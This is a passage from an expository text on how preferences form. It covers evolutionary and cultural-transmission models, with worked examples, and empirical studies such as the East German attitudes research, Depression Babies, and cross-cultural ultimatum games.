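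*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo 2017) showed that this works only if recognition is reliable when it happens. Suppose instead that everyone always has a hunch about the other person that is right 51 times in 100, and that newcomers make up 1 per cent of the population. Someone who seems to be a newcomer still has only about a 1 per cent chance of being one. The newcomers would do favours in about half their meetings, nearly always for outsiders, and would lose money. Pardo proved that when signals are almost uninformative, all the equilibria in which a lone deviator would lose are stable again, however often people receive the signals.

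People can also fake a preference. A responder who looks proud but would take £2 gets £5 when the act works and £2 when it fails, while a truly proud responder gets £5 or nothing. Fakers therefore multiply, and proposers lose their reason to believe signs of pride. In the model in *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), people's ability to deceive and their ability to detect deception evolve along with their preferences.

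Seeing isn't always necessary. Suppose that in Binmore's Prisoner's Dilemma some people simply like playing Dove, and that everyone meets their own type with probability $r$ and a random person otherwise. Against the same random opponent, a Dove earns 1 less than a Hawk. Among their own types, a Dove earns 1 more. The Doves' overall advantage is

$$r - (1 - r) = 2r - 1,$$

so a liking for Dove spreads if $r$ is above one half, as it might be among relatives who mostly deal with each other.

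People can also choose whom to deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that selfish people can then lose out, because they may get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium with one another. It also shows that people who want the efficient outcome can fail to prevail.

Evolutionary models show that almost any attitude to other people could have evolved under some conditions. To explain the attitudes people actually have, we would need to know how well our ancestors could recognize one another's attitudes and how much they interacted with people like themselves, and we have no record of either.

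### Learning from parents

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, modelled upbringing instead. Each family has one parent and one child, and each parent has one of two traits, say patience or impatience. A parent passes on her trait directly with some probability. Otherwise, the child copies someone picked at random from the population.

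Suppose that 30 per cent of parents are patient, and that patient parents succeed directly 40 per cent of the time and impatient ones 20 per cent. A patient parent's child is patient with probability

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.58,$$

and an impatient parent's child with probability $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$. In the next generation, the patient share is

$$0.3 \times 0.58 + 0.7 \times 0.24 = 0.342,$$

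or 34.2 per cent. More generally, if $q$ is the patient share and $d_P$ and $d_I$ are the two success rates, the share changes by $q(1-q)(d_P - d_I)$ in each generation. If the rates stayed at 0.4 and 0.2, almost everyone would end up patient.

But parents can choose how hard to try. Bisin and Verdier assume "imperfect empathy", which means that a parent cares about her child but judges the child's actions by her own preferences. She therefore wants the child to share them. Let $V$ be how much better it is for her if the child does, and suppose that a success rate of $d$ costs her $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$ in time and trouble. Her efforts make a difference only if the child would otherwise have copied someone with the other trait, which for a patient parent has probability $1-q$. So she raises $d$ until a little more of it would cost as much as it is worth:

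$$cd = (1-q)V, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{V}{c}(1-q).$$

The more patient people there are, the less she does, because her child will probably pick up patience anyway. If $V/c$ is 4/7 for patient parents and 2/3 for impatient ones, the success rates at 30 per cent are again 0.4 and 0.2, but now they change as the shares do:

| Patient share now | Patient parents succeed | Impatient parents succeed | Patient share next |
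| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 51% | 7% | 14% |
| 30% | 40% | 20% | 34% |
| 46% | 31% | 31% | 46% |
| 80% | 11% | 53% | 73% |

The population moves towards 46 per cent from any starting mix that includes both types. Bisin and Verdier prove that both traits persist whenever parents put less effort into passing on their own trait as it becomes more common, and none once everybody has it. They show that this also holds when the two groups have different numbers of children.

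The mixture of the two traits settles at a point that depends on how much each group minds having a child of the other type. Patience can survive even if it brings no advantage, whereas in the evolutionary models the trait with the higher payoff spreads. The model assumes the two traits and the parents' wish for children like themselves, and derives the mixture. It can't explain how patience began, since a population without any patient people never acquires any. But economists can infer how strong the parents' wish is, as Bisin and Verdier later did with Giorgio Topa for religion in the United States, using whom people married and which religion their children adopted.

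### East Germans after reunification

Germany's division came close to an experiment on a whole society's upbringing, because the border was determined by the Allies' bargaining and the positions of their armies, not by Germans' opinions about the state. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) therefore used West Germans as a guide to what East Germans would have thought without communism. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers for a large household survey had asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in situations such as unemployment, illness and old age. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces".

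In 1997, people who had lived in East Germany before reunification were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs and families to want the state to be mostly or wholly responsible. The gap was widest among those who had lived longest under communism. For people born after 1975 it was 3 to 11 points, depending on the question, and for people born in 1930 or earlier it was 21 to 49. By 2002 the overall gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. At that pace, it would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification.

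About three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, so perhaps the people who disliked a powerful state had already left. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if this were the only cause of the gap, it would stay the same for each person who remained. But about two thirds of the narrowing came from people who changed their minds between the two surveys. Sascha Becker and colleagues argued in 2020 that the two regions already differed before the division, which would make West Germans a less reliable comparison group. The effect of age is harder to explain by such earlier differences.

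It is unclear whether communism changed what East Germans wanted or only what they believed. About a quarter of the gap between East and West Germans reflects the money that poorer eastern states receive from the rest of the country, which gives their residents a selfish reason to favour a generous state. East Germans were also 11 points more likely to agree that social conditions determine their possibilities in life, and someone who blames poverty on society may want the state to relieve it without having unusual values. Allowing for this belief narrowed the gap only slightly, but Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln measured the belief with one vague question. East Germans may also favour state pensions because they have seen the state run them well. Wanting state pensions is a preference about means, like a firm's wish for a quota, and can change when people learn how well the means work.

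When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, a gap between easterners and westerners remained. On average, people who had answered in earlier years had stopped converging after 2002. Young people born after reunification to eastern parents wanted more from the state than those with western parents, wherever they now lived. They had never lived under communism, so this fits Bisin and Verdier's account of parents passing preferences to their children, although parents can pass on beliefs just as easily.

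### Crashes and caution

In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel asked whether living through bad years on the stock market makes people avoid risk. They used American surveys of household finances from 1960 to 2007 and worked out the average stock return over each person's lifetime. Recent years count for more, with the return from $k$ years ago getting a weight proportional to

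$$(\text{age} - k)^{\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1.5, which is close to Malmendier and Nagel's estimates, last year's return makes up about 8.3 per cent of a 30-year-old's average and 3.6 per cent of a 70-year-old's. If the market fell by 40 per cent last year instead of rising by 10, the younger person's average is 4.1 points lower and the older person's is 1.8 points lower. Malmendier and Nagel could therefore compare people who faced the same market in the same year but had different histories. Those with worse histories said they were less willing to take financial risks, were less likely to own stocks, and put a smaller share of their savings into stocks if they owned any.

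They were also more pessimistic about future returns, so their caution may come at least partly from their beliefs rather than a dislike of risk. As with Ruth's bets on the rain, we can't tell from their choices alone how much of it does.

Researchers have tried to separate beliefs from preferences by asking people about each. Hoffmann and Post (2012), in *How Return and Risk Experiences Shape Investor Beliefs and Preferences*, matched investors' trading records with monthly surveys and found that good past returns raised both the returns investors expected and their tolerance for risk. Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2024), in *What makes depression babies different*, ran an experiment in which some investors lived through a crash and others learnt about one from graphs. Those who lived through it took less risk afterwards, but neither their expectations, which they were paid to state accurately,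 nor their measured risk preferences had discernibly changed. Across all the investors, risk-taking was related to measured risk preferences and not to expectations, so a change in preferences is the more likely explanation. It is also possible that the crash taught people a habit of caution that neither measure picks up.

People may also draw different lessons from experience. In *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found that Germans brought up in the West's market economy were more likely to own stocks if they had lived through more economic growth, but that this didn't hold for everyone they studied.

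### Bargaining in fifteen societies

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues ran the ultimatum game and similar games in 15 small-scale societies of hunters, herders and farmers, and reported the results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) and *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005). The average offer ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The model of purely selfish players failed in every society. Offers and contributions tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together. Differences between individuals, such as wealth or age, did not help to predict who was generous.

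A low offer in the ultimatum game may only show that the proposer expects it to be accepted. The Machiguenga almost never refused an offer, so proposers had little reason to offer more. Refusals are better evidence of preferences, because a responder knows what she is turning down. But among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues connect this with local customs in which accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in at an awkward time. If that is right, the responders refused because they thought the offer came with an obligation, not because they valued money less than students do. The option they turned down was therefore different from the one the experimenters had in mind.

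Players elsewhere also took the games for something familiar. The Orma of Kenya named a game about contributing to a common fund after *harambee*, their practice of collecting money for village projects. This supports Binmore and Shaked's suspicion that an experiment triggers a norm that people bring with them. The experiments are good evidence that daily life affects how people bargain, but weaker evidence that it changes their preferences over sums of money. With only 15 societies, it is hard to tell whether markets make people generous or generous people find it easier to trade.

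### What institutions teach

Samuel Bowles, an economist on Henrich's team, had argued in 1998 that markets and other institutions affect the tastes of the people who live with them. To distinguish changes in taste from responses to changes in price, he counted preferences as endogenous only if experience makes people behave differently in the same situation.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a case in 2000 that seems to pass this test. Several day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, and they went on doing so after the centres dropped the fine, though their situation was then the same as before it began. Perhaps they had stopped feeling guilty. Or perhaps they had learnt from the small fine that lateness didn't bother the staff much, which would again be a change of belief.

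The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1987 that people form preferences by defending or opposing ways of life. He borrowed from the anthropologist Mary Douglas a way of classifying these by how strongly people belong to a group and how many rules bind them:

| | Few rules | Many rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weak group** | Individualism | Fatalism |
| **Strong group** | Egalitarianism | Hierarchy |

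On this account, someone can form a view on a subject she knows little about by asking whether a policy would strengthen or weaken her way of life. An egalitarian who does not know how a reactor works might oppose nuclear power because large organisations and technical experts run it. Her opposition is a derived preference, based on an attachment to her way of life that comes from the people she lives among. To avoid circularity, we would have to identify that way of life from how her workplace, church or household is organised, rather than from her opinions.

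Constructivist scholars of international relations hold that what states want depends on shared ideas about who they are. Alexander Wendt argued in 1992 that the absence of a world government doesn't by itself make states compete for power. In his account, when two states first meet, each learns from the other's gestures how to regard it, and they may become either friends or enemies. He later remarked that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones.

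A rational choice theorist can account for this with beliefs alone, since Americans don't expect Britain to use its weapons against them. Wendt makes the stronger claim that friends also care about each other's safety for its own sake. Martha Finnemore offered better evidence in the 1990s. Dozens of governments set up science policy offices after officials of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, promoted the idea that a modern state should have one. She found that the amount of research a country did was a poor predictor of whether it had such an office. Some governments may have believed an office would make them richer, but the wish for one seems to have come from outside.

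### Supplying inputs to models of choice

Rational choice theorists usually reply that findings like these supply inputs to their models rather than replace them. Even if Wendt can explain why two states are friends, we still need to work out what they will do when, say, each wants the other to pay for their common defence. In *Preferences and Situations* (2005), edited by Ira Katznelson and Barry Weingast, historically minded scholars and rational choice theorists looked for common ground in how institutions shape the preferences people act on.

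Weingast's own chapter is about how people come to change sides at turning points such as the American Revolution, and numbers show how little needs to change. Suppose that a moderate colonist values staying in the empire at 10 if the British government means well and at 0 if it intends tyranny, and values independence, after a war, at 4. If he puts the probability of tyranny at 0.2, staying is worth 8. Then Parliament closes the port of Boston. He thinks a tyrannical government would do this with probability 0.9 and a well-meaning one with probability 0.1, so his probability of tyranny rises to

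$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

Staying is now worth about 3.1 to him, and he prefers independence. His values for the outcomes have not changed, although a historian would say that his preferences have.

James Druckman and Arthur Lupia take a similar view in their 2000 review of research on how people form political preferences. They treat a preference as a ranking of objects that rests on beliefs about the objects' attributes. On their view, to explain why a voter came to prefer one candidate, we have to explain what she learnt about the candidates and why she trusted her sources. This accounts well for derived preferences, but not for why she values the attributes.

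Some scholars reject this division of labour. James March and Johan Olsen argued that people often ask what someone in their position ought to do, without ranking the outcomes. A rational choice theorist can describe this as a preference for doing what is appropriate, but then needs separate evidence for that preference, as with the duty to vote.

Treating preferences as inputs also requires that they stay stable while people respond to the change being modelled. East Germans' attitudes to the state moved by a few points in five years, so an economist could safely take them as given when forecasting next year's vote on pensions. But a day-care manager who took parents' attitudes as given, and asked only how they would respond to a price, would have wrongly predicted fewer late collections.
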